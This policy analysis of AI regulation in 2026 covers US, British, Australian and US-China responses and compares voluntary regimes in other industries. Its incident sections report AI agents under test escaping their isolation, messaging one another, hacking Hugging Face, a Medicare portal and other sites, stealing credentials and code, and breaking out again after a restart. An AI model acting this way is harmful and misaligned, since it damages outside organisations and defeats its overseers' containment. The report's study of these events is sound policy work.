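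Its effect on negotiations in Congress may have been larger. Cruz wants any federal law to deal with state laws, and the Obernolte-Trahan bill would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call reports that this made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak.

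State laws make agreement on a federal law harder to reach. Safety advocates might accept a weak federal law as better than nothing if California had not passed SB 53, but a weak federal law that replaced SB 53 could leave them worse off. For companies, a light federal rule might cost less than the state laws it removed, which helps to explain why some of them ask for national legislation while opposing state bills.

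There is a good argument for a single national rule, since frontier models are the same product in every state and fifty incompatible sets of tests would waste a lot of effort. But the three state laws on frontier models are similar, because New York and Illinois largely followed California, so the burden of different rules is still mostly a prediction. Replacing these laws with a weak federal one would immediately remove enforceable duties.

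### Britain puts international talks first

The British government faces far fewer obstacles, because a prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass a bill. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. It won a large majority but had not introduced a bill to create those rules by the end of 2026.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports Prime Minister Andy Burnham's view that international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September 2026. On 30 November, Burnham proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies,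 to seek agreement in 2027 on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

Burnham has a practical reason for this order. Most frontier developers are American, and if they disliked a British rule, they might delay releases in Britain or cooperate less with its AI Security Institute, which needs their consent for access. An international agreement would spread that risk across several countries. But the G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so its members may agree only on principles that none of them finds inconvenient. The British government has the votes to pass a law, but if it waits for the G20, its timetable will depend on governments that may not want such a law.

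Britain's delay suggests that obstacles in Congress only partly explain why rules have stayed voluntary. Britain has few comparable obstacles, but its government depends on the companies and worries about acting alone.

### The US-China talks of autumn 2026

The American and Chinese governments began discussing AI risks directly that autumn. After a September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

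Trump and Xi Jinping talked about AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

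So far the talks have produced promises between governments even vaguer than the companies' own. Neither country can check what the other does inside its laboratories, and neither has accepted a limit that would slow it down. The incident channel is the most useful result, because it could help officials decide quickly whether an attack on their country's computers by an escaped agent from the other country was deliberate.

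The talks also weaken one argument against an American law. If Trump and Xi both want guardrails, American politicians can't simply assume that China will ignore safety while the United States regulates. They can still reasonably doubt that China will keep an unwritten promise.

### The case for and against voluntary rules

**Learning before legislating.** Tillis's plan treats voluntary rules as a trial, after which Congress would keep what works. Londono likewise sees the Accord as a path toward a self-regulatory standard. California's experience gives this approach some support. Companies wrote the first safety frameworks voluntarily, and the state then required every large developer to have one. In 2022, when no frameworks existed, lawmakers would have found it harder to specify what one should contain.

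But lawmakers can learn from a trial only if they see the results. The government has published few of its tests of frontier models, the August framework is still secret, and the Accord sends audit reports to company boards, so Congress sees very little of what the companies learn. Tillis's plan would be more convincing if companies had to publish what they found during the voluntary stage.

**A mistake written into law is hard to undo.** Paul's objection to the Kennedy bill is serious because the obstacles that make a law hard to pass also make it hard to repeal. A company can drop a useless voluntary test within a month, but it might still be running the test ten years later if Congress had required it.

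Congress can limit this risk by giving a law an expiry date. The Obernolte-Trahan bill already sets one for preemption, and a duty to test models could also expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Congress can also set a general duty and let an agency update the details, as Warner's bill would have done with its safety board.

Cruz's objection that the board would have too much power is therefore central to the disagreement. He would prefer a role for "independent judges". His worry is reasonable, since an administration could use the board to punish a company it disliked, and Anthropic's experience in June shows how much harm a sudden decision can do. Judges would protect companies from such abuse, but they work slowly and have no laboratory for testing models. A better compromise might be to let the board set standards and give companies a quick appeal to a court. The Commerce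 Department acted against Anthropic without a board, so leaving the rules voluntary doesn't remove the danger of political misuse.

Schatz argued in the Senate that companies preparing for "the biggest IPOs in human history" could not be trusted to put safety before shareholders. Their recent conduct has been mixed. In November, Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models, and Basu reports that Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, and either company can reverse its decision whenever it chooses.

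Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, makes a broader version of Schatz's argument. As Duball quotes him, only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the harm, because the American people bear the consequences of the developers' unsafe decisions. "Only" is too strong, since the Seoul promise led several companies to publish safety frameworks, and outside evaluators now work inside some of those companies. But better wording can't solve the problem he identifies. Even an honest company with an excellent framework will take more risk than the public would choose if most of the damage falls on other people.

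**Waiting for understanding.** Paul wants Congress to understand AI before regulating it. That would be good advice if the technology were settling down, but frontier developers replace their models so often that Congress may not understand the models of 2026 fairly well until 2029, when hardly anyone will still be using them. A lawmaker who accepts Paul's test could find a reason to wait every year, so it matters whether Paul can say what evidence would be enough.

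## What the AI incidents of 2026 changed

The events of 2026 are a first test of the common expectation that voluntary rules last until a serious incident and then give way to law. That summer, agents under test at OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government website, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar cases. By early December, companies had held back models, six of them had signed the Accord and California had sued OpenAI. But no legislature appears to have passed a law in response, and no company appears to have paid a penalty.

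### The theory of focusing events

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied this pattern in the 1990s. He used the term *focusing event* for a sudden harm that pushes a problem up the political agenda. To have that potential, an event must be fairly rare and must either do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm. The harm should fall on a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers should learn of it at about the same time. If officials and companies know first, they can agree on an account of what happened before anyone else joins the debate.

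A harmful event only creates an opportunity for policy change. Organised groups then have to use it by presenting the harm as a failure of policy and pressing for a remedy. Environmental groups did this well after the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill. Hurricanes often did more damage but led to less new policy, because few organised groups campaigned about them.

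Birkland's theory therefore predicts less than people commonly expect from an incident. It predicts only that a law becomes more likely, especially if the victims are easy to see and somebody has a bill ready.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that the company never meant to release. They were supposed to work in isolation, but they reached the internet and looked for the answers to their test at Hugging Face.

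According to OpenAI's technical report, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its systems on 19 July. It contacted Hugging Face the next day about exposed credentials, realised that the two events were probably connected, and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, ten days after the compromise began. OpenAI (2026) later reported that the agents had also entered four accounts on other services.

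Ten days was quick compared with OpenAI's other cases, but the company had missed warnings for weeks. On 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet when they shouldn't have. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service, and OpenAI took it offline. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents found another way out the next day. The company accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

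The 2023 White House commitments did little in these incidents. OpenAI had promised to share information about attempts to get around safeguards, which might have covered the warnings of May and June, but the promise set no deadline or threshold of seriousness. OpenAI had also promised to test its models' hacking abilities, and it was running that kind of test when it caused the harm, but the commitments set no standard for containing models during testing.

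### The Australian Medicare portal

The Australian breach happened earlier but came to light later. Emails and text messages released to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order, show where the time went:

- **19 June:** An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.
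- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security staff have recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of past runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff notice the email.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator have now heard.

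The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or other personal information.

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days between the breach and the prime minister's office hearing of it. The search through past runs explains some of the delay, but not the 29 days between 12 August and the email. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), called the timing and method of disclosure "inadequate".

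The delay is much harder to call a breach of the 2023 commitments. OpenAI had promised to share information about risks with governments, and it eventually did. The promise did not specify how soon a company must do so or whom it must contact.

### Anthropic, Meta and the cases that followed

Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino. Meta disclosed its own testing incident in early August. The table compares the disclosures.

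| Incident | Known harm | When it became known | Who heard, and how | Relevant promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Stolen credentials, code and limited internal data | The victim announced it after 5 days and OpenAI after 10 | Law enforcement and the public from Hugging Face; then both from OpenAI | Sharing information on risks, with no deadline |
| OpenAI and Medicare | Access to non-public files; no sign of access to patient records | OpenAI told the agency after 83 days | A government inbox, then ministers' offices nine days later | Sharing information with governments, with no deadline |
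| Anthropic's four cases | Unauthorised access to other organisations' systems | Anthropic had disclosed a case by early August and another by 10 September | The public, through company reports | Sharing information on risks; no promise of public incident reports |
| Meta's case | A model went beyond its test environment | Early August | The public, though many details came from the press | Same as for Anthropic |

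OpenAI disclosed more incidents in stages. On 16 September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing a new process for staff to report problems. Ten days later, *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (SecurityWeek, 2026) covered unexpected activity on several federal sites. By then OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) described cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

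OpenAI did not find all of its agents' attacks itself. In *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, Nolan (2026) reported that outside researchers had found undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites, an American data site and the University of New Mexico. The researchers also found signs that agents might still have been active in September, two months after OpenAI promised stronger controls. A list of incidents that relies on companies searching their own records is therefore likely to be incomplete.

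### Models that companies paused or shelved

The companies responded fastest. By 28 July, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion and restricted researchers' access to it. It also tightened its research systems, accepting that this would slow its work.

In August, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reported a two-week halt after the company found security risks in its next model, Astra. A Futurism article, excerpted in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (lamplighter, 2026), called the halt indefinite. It linked the halt to the escape of the agents and to OpenAI's conclusion that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the level at which it had promised to halt development.

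OpenAI's halt is among the best evidence that a safety framework can restrain a company. OpenAI acted when it thought the model might have crossed the threshold, without waiting to be sure. But the halt came a few weeks after the most embarrassing incident in the company's history, so we can't tell what the framework would have achieved alone. The halt was also short enough that GPT-6 Astra was on the market by the end of September.

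OpenAI then cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). A cancelled launch hurts a developer more than a pause in training, because customers and investors notice it. Still, a developer that releases several versions a year can correct the fault in the next one, so it loses weeks or months of sales but keeps its place at the frontier.

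Anthropic's pause in November had less to do with the summer's incidents, since it followed the company's finding about AI-accelerated research.

### Responses by early December 2026

The table covers the first six months after the Medicare breach, less two weeks.

| Response | What happened | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Company decisions | OpenAI deactivated a prototype, halted some training and cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | The training halt was over; Anthropic had paused general releases of new advanced models |
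| New promises | Six companies signed the Accord; OpenAI revised its process for reporting misbehaviour by models | The Accord's first deadlines were due on 31 December |
| Investigations | Australia ordered a rapid review; California investigated OpenAI | Australia had accepted all 18 recommendations; California had sued |
| Private lawsuits | Nonprofits filed two suits | Neither had reached trial |
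| Bills | Two senators tried to pass bills on frontier models | Both blocked, and due to expire in January 2027 |
| Laws passed | Apparently none in response to the incidents | Australia planned legislation for 2027 |
| Penalties paid | Apparently none | California was seeking civil penalties from OpenAI |

The speed of each response depended largely on how many people had to agree. OpenAI could stop its own training in a day. The White House needed six signatures for the Accord and got them about ten weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure. Passing a law would have required a legislature to agree, and none had acted.

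The new promises addressed some of what had gone wrong. The Accord includes a clause on models that hack, which the 2023 commitments lacked. *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the six cases disclosed in September prompted OpenAI to update its framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. But the Accord doesn't require companies to tell victims anything.

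### Why Australia went further than Washington

On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator. Companies would also have to report breaches, according to the Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) explains that the regulator could penalise a company that refused independent checks of its models or failed to notify the government quickly of a cyber incident. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The Attorney-General's Department said the institute had already begun testing frontier systems.

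Australia went further than the United States by planning a regulator, but the amount of harm can't explain why, because its breach was the smaller one. The agents reached production systems and copied private code at Hugging Face, an American company, and the US government responded with a voluntary accord.

One difference is that the Australian victim was the government itself. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese could complain directly to Altman and call the incident "completely unacceptable", and he had to answer for the security of a public service. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that his government also ordered departments to urgently review their outdated computer systems. Another difference is that most of the cost of a new Australian rule would fall on foreign companies, whereas American politicians worry about slowing down their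 own.

Australia also had a plan ready almost two months before OpenAI's email. Albanese's speech of 15 July, *AI in Australia's interests* (2026), set out the government's approach to AI, and the accompanying announcement of the same title by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised national standards with clear rules. The breach therefore didn't start Australia's move toward regulation, but it probably explains the emphasis on rapid notification, which had failed in this case. This fits Birkland's theory well. In Washington, by contrast, senators had several competing bills and no agreed text.

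Australia still depends on frontier AI developers. The PM&C review recommends exchanging staff with them and encouraging them to set up research and safety work in the country, partly to gain influence over them. A government that is trying to attract these companies may find it harder to impose large penalties on them.

### What held the response back

The incidents did little visible harm. Nobody died, and there is no sign that patients' records leaked. Albanese described the direct effects of the Medicare breach as minor. The PM&C review found the incident significant mainly for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness, and called it a "galvanising opportunity". Birkland's definition includes events that reveal a possible greater harm, but they help campaigners less than an oil-covered coast does. Lawmakers have to imagine what an agent might do next time, and opponents of a law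 can reply that the greater harm hasn't happened.

**No victims campaigned.** Alaskan fishermen had lost their income and had good reason to press for a law. Hugging Face was more forgiving. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed "there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI gave the company access to models for cyber defence, and the two worked together on the investigation. That was probably good for security, but it left nonprofits, which had suffered no direct loss, to argue the case against OpenAI. Many of the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI warned may also have preferred not to publicise that an agent had probed their systems.

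A company that reports its own incident can choose the day, describe the cause and announce a remedy at the same time. OpenAI's first statement on Hugging Face did all of this and presented the event partly as a lesson for the whole industry. Releasing later cases in batches also spread the attention over three months. Nobody has shown that OpenAI spread it out on purpose, and a long search through old records naturally produces results in batches.

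Candour deserves some credit, since a company that hid its incidents would have left lawmakers with even less to act on. But self-disclosure seems to calm people only when it is prompt. In Australia, the delay became one of the main complaints, and officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. In Birkland's ideal case, the public and policymakers learn of an event at the same time, but here the company knew a month before the agency, and the agency knew more than a week before ministers' offices.

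The incidents exposed gaps in the law. Pho found that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the threshold for reporting under California's SB 53. In Australia, some experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted. When a reporter asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, he didn't answer directly. Hacking laws are hard to apply when nobody at the company knew of the break-in, and LASST's suit in California faces the same problem.

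A gap in the law prevents a quick penalty but gives lawmakers a specific problem to fix. The Australian review suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Such an offence would normally apply only to future conduct, so it would not help prosecute OpenAI for the June breach.

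### A slow response or a missed opportunity?

Five months may be too short a test. Congress took 17 months to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, although the damage was on television every night and the arguments were old. At that pace, a law responding to the Hugging Face intrusion would pass in December 2027. The lack of a law by December 2026 is therefore weak evidence against the theory, although one oil spill doesn't show how long lawmakers normally take.

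Those who think the response is only slow also have to explain why lawmakers would still care in a year. Court cases could keep their attention, because they produce new evidence and headlines long after an event, as California's investigation of OpenAI has already begun to do. Further disclosures would also help, unless people start to see them as routine.

By the end of 2027, three kinds of evidence should make it easier to tell a slow response from a missed opportunity:

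- **The content of new laws.** A general AI law could have other causes, since Australia had planned its standards already and Democrats in Congress campaigned on AI. A duty to report an agent's unauthorised access within days, even if nobody is hurt, would point to the incidents of 2026, because existing rules failed on exactly this point.
- **Penalties.** A judgment or a substantial settlement over the Hugging Face or Medicare case would show that the legal response had been under way all along. If the cases fail because no law applies and legislators leave the law as it is, the opportunity will have passed.
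- **The Australian bill.** The government has accepted the recommendations and named a year, so a slow response should produce at least a bill with a regulator, penalties and a reporting deadline. A bill without those features, or another round of consultation, would suggest that the urgency had faded.

A larger incident in 2027 would make the test inconclusive, because any law that followed could be a response to the new harm. If there is no such incident, the two explanations may each be right in a different country. Australia already looks more like a case of slow change, because it has a plan and a timetable, and its government was itself the victim. Congress has no such plan or timetable, so the incidents of 2026 could well lead to no federal law.

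## How long voluntary rules lasted in other industries

Voluntary rules in other industries have lasted from five years to more than forty, and those that lasted longest were not always the best kept. American chemical companies still run a programme from 1988 that doesn't seem to have reduced their pollution. European carmakers delivered about three-quarters of the emissions cut they had promised for 2008, and the European Union replaced their promise with a law.

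### Chemicals: a programme without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Von Knebel's case study *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, written to draw lessons for AI standards, describes a survey of Canadians that Dow ran at the time. People within six kilometres of a Dow plant had opinions about Dow itself, while people further away judged it by the industry, so a well-run company couldn't protect its reputation alone.

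The chemical industry's American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. The association could expel members but had never done so, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason it had expelled no one was that antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

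King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using the toxic emissions that federal law required plants to report. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

Members started out dirtier than comparable firms and improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. Neither test showed members improving faster, though the second is weak evidence either way because it depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

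The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members' emissions fell too, so looking only at members could have made the programme seem responsible for the drop.

Firms that expect trouble cutting pollution may be more likely to join, which would make the programme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this, partly by using facts about a firm's other plants. Strict air rules at a New Jersey plant, for example, might make its owner more willing to join but shouldn't directly change emissions at the owner's Louisiana plant. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, which would cancel more than three years of the industry's average progress.

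The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. The method assumes that a company doesn't transfer cleaner technology between its plants. An earlier version of the work, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average effect on pollution per employee, and found increases of 7–9% in only some calculations. Still, none of these studies found that members cut pollution more than they otherwise would have.

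The results for accidents were better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different method, matching members with similar non-members, gave an effect less than a quarter as large. The results may differ from those for pollution because an explosion costs the plant's owner a lot of money, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

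### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the association decided to require outside certification, and the requirement took effect in 2005. Debra Phillips, who managed the programme, wrote that progress had levelled off in some areas and that outsiders were calling for independent oversight. Some members objected that certification would turn the programme into paperwork and had not been shown to improve results.

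The sceptics seem to have been right about the results. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Neither result rules out a small benefit. But the certifiers examined companies' management systems, and a company can document its system well even if its targets are easy to meet.

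Responsible Care has lasted anyway. The American Chemistry Council's *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry* describes it as a current programme with compulsory outside audits. It probably survived because it helped its members. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others after the programme began.

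The law also came to require most of what the programme required, though nobody abolished the voluntary rules. According to Phillips, 87% of the programme went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002.

The association added a security code to the programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Von Knebel argues that this code paved the way for the 2007 federal rules on protecting chemical plants from terrorists. Congress let those rules lapse in July 2023, while the voluntary code remained in place, so laws don't always replace voluntary rules permanently.

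### Cars: a target that anyone could check

In July 1998 ACEA, the European carmakers' association, promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The average for all new cars had been 186 grams in 1995. The promise had a numerical target, a deadline and official data to check it against, and none of the AI commitments has all three.

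The carmakers' commitment also had an explicit threat behind it. The European Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998) stated that the Commission would consider binding legislation if they failed to meet it. ACEA, for its part, assumed it would face no new rules on emissions as long as it kept its word. The theory of regulatory threat describes this kind of bargain.

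The weakness was the collective target. All 11 carmakers agreed to "make every endeavour" to contribute, but none had a target of its own. A company that sold heavy, powerful cars could leave the cuts to its competitors without breaking any promise.

The intermediate goals were also weak. By 2000 some carmakers were to offer models emitting 120 grams or less, but a few such models could leave the average almost unchanged. DieselNet's *EU* gives a target range for the average of 165–170 grams by 2003, and the average was already 169 in 2000. The Commission had said it would review the agreement and consider a law if the carmakers missed that range, but their 2003 average was 162.5, below the range. Over the next three years they cut the average by less than 1 gram a year, though they needed to cut it by 4.5 grams a year.

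The pace then picked up to nearly 4 grams a year between 2006 and 2008. The Commission had announced in February 2007 that it would propose a law, so the threat of one may have worked once it became concrete. But *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, also credits record oil prices and new taxes based on cars' emissions.

By 2008 ACEA's average was 152.3 grams, according to the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010). Figures in the Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010) imply that buyers switching to diesel account for at most about a fifth of the fall since 2000. All these figures come from laboratory tests, and emissions fell less on the road. Japanese and Korean makers, who had promised to meet ACEA's target in 2009, came within 3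 grams of it, partly because a recession led people to buy smaller cars.

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) replaced the promise almost 11 years after ACEA made it. It set an average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre for new cars. It also fixed the main flaw in the voluntary design by giving each manufacturer its own target and charging those that exceeded it. The first binding limit took effect in 2012, 14 years after the original promise. It applied to 65% of each manufacturer's new cars that year and to all of them by 2015.

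### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every operator joined. The operators shared a strong interest in preventing another accident, because one at any plant could have led the public to demand that all of them close.

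Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team that includes experienced staff from other operators to inspect each plant. It grades the plant, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. The operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The owner of a badly run plant therefore pays more for insurance and is embarrassed in front of its peers.

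INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can close them. King and Lenox report that by 2000 INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. They quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

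The safety record supports Rees up to a point. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the end of the 1990s it had fewer than one. But the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Because every operator joined INPO, researchers have no non-members to compare, and nobody can tell how much of the improvement each body caused. Both bodies also missed problems. In 2002, after years of visits by both, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only the thin inner lining to hold in the pressure at that spot.

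The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is now 47 years old. The law never replaced it because it has always worked alongside regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was already regulating reactors when their operators founded INPO.

### Online platforms: a code that became part of a law

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the EU's code of practice on disinformation in October 2018. They promised, among other things, to label political advertisements, close fake accounts and stop advertising money from reaching sites that spread falsehoods. Each platform reported on its own work. The Commission reviewed the code in 2020 and found that the platforms applied it inconsistently and that there were no common indicators for comparing them, and nobody could say whether the code had reduced disinformation.

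A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories and 128 specific measures. Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, left in May 2023. Leaving carried no penalty, but the EU had already passed the Digital Services Act, which began to apply to the largest platforms, including Twitter, that August. The act requires them to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

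In September 2023 the measurement company TrustLab compared six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain and found that disinformation was easiest to come across on Twitter, by then renamed X. But Musk had also dismissed many of its moderators, and leaving the code was probably another result of the same change in policy, so the comparison doesn't show that the code had restrained the other platforms.

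The code formally became part of the Digital Services Act's system in July 2025. Companies can still decline to sign, but auditors check whether signatories do what they promised, and the Commission can use the code as a benchmark. Some platforms promised less as the change approached. Google, for instance, told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube.

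### The four cases compared

| | Chemicals | Cars | Nuclear power | Online platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1988 | 1998 | 1979 | 2018 |
| Outside checks | None required until 2005, then certification of management systems | Official data on average emissions | Inspections of every plant by INPO and peers | None at first; audits under the act |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | None for a single company | Insurance costs, peer pressure, disclosure to the regulator | None until the act applied |
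| Number of firms | 130 to 160 in the 1990s | 11 | A few dozen at the start | 4 at the start |
| Credible regulator | For pollution law, but not for the programme itself | Yes, with an explicit threat of legislation | Yes, with power to close a plant | From 2023 |
| Years until binding rules | About 14 until law covered most of it | 11 until the regulation, 14 until the first limit | Already in place | 5 |
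| Result | No sign of lower pollution; probably fewer accidents | About three-quarters of the promised cut | Much safer plants, with credit shared with the regulator | Unknown |

Voluntary rules worked best where somebody acted on what the inspectors found. Chemical companies got outside certifiers in 2005, and nothing measurable changed. In contrast, a poor grade from INPO could raise a nuclear plant's insurance costs and, in the worst case, lead the NRC to step in. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties. King adds in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes also have impartial evaluation and a forum for changing the rules.

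The eleven carmakers had never agreed what each company had to do to keep their joint promise. This made it harder for them to hold one another to it, so being a much smaller group than the 150 chemical companies helped them less than one might expect. INPO grades each plant separately, so a good average can't conceal one plant's poor results.

Whether law replaced a voluntary regime depended little on how well companies kept their promises. The carmakers came closer to their target than chemical companies did on pollution, yet only the carmakers' promise ended. Their target made the failure obvious, and the Commission had already said what it would do if they missed it. A vague promise is harder to break and so may last longer, which is one reason to be wary of treating survival as success. The platforms' code was vague too, but the EU was already writing a general law for online services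 and could include disinformation in it.

### What a replacement rate implies

Suppose that in any given year there is a fixed chance, *h*, that binding rules replace a voluntary regime. The chance that the regime lasts *t* years is then

(1 − h)^t

If a voluntary rule has a 15% chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting five years is 0.85⁵, or 44%. The table shows how this chance changes with the annual rate.

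| Yearly chance of replacement | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Even odds of replacement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 34 years |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 14 years |
| 15% | 44% | 20% | 4 years |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | 2 years |

The 44% chance of lasting five years applies to a new regime. The White House commitments of July 2023 had already lasted almost three and a half years by December 2026, if only a federal law counts as replacing them. At a 15% yearly risk of replacement, their chance of lasting five years would then be about 77%. This is higher only because they have less time left to get through, since the model assumes the same yearly risk however long a regime has lasted.

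A fixed rate is also unrealistic, because laws tend to follow elections and accidents. A regime might face a 5% chance of replacement in each of four quiet years and a 40% chance in the year after a disaster. Its chance of lasting all five years would be 49%, close to the 44% above, but most of the risk would fall in the last year. Surviving the four quiet years would therefore be weak evidence that the regime would survive the fifth.

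### Why four cases can't supply the rate for AI

One way to estimate *h* is to divide the number of replacements by the total years the regimes have lasted. The carmakers' promise ended after 11 years and the platforms' code after 5, while Responsible Care has run for 38 years and INPO for 47. That makes two replacements in 101 years, or about 2% a year.

But INPO arguably shouldn't count, because it never stood in for a law, and one could say that law had replaced most of Responsible Care by 2002. That would make three replacements in 30 years, or 10% a year. These two judgements about definitions alone lower the chance of lasting five years from 90% to 59%. Even on the first count, two replacements are so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7% a year.

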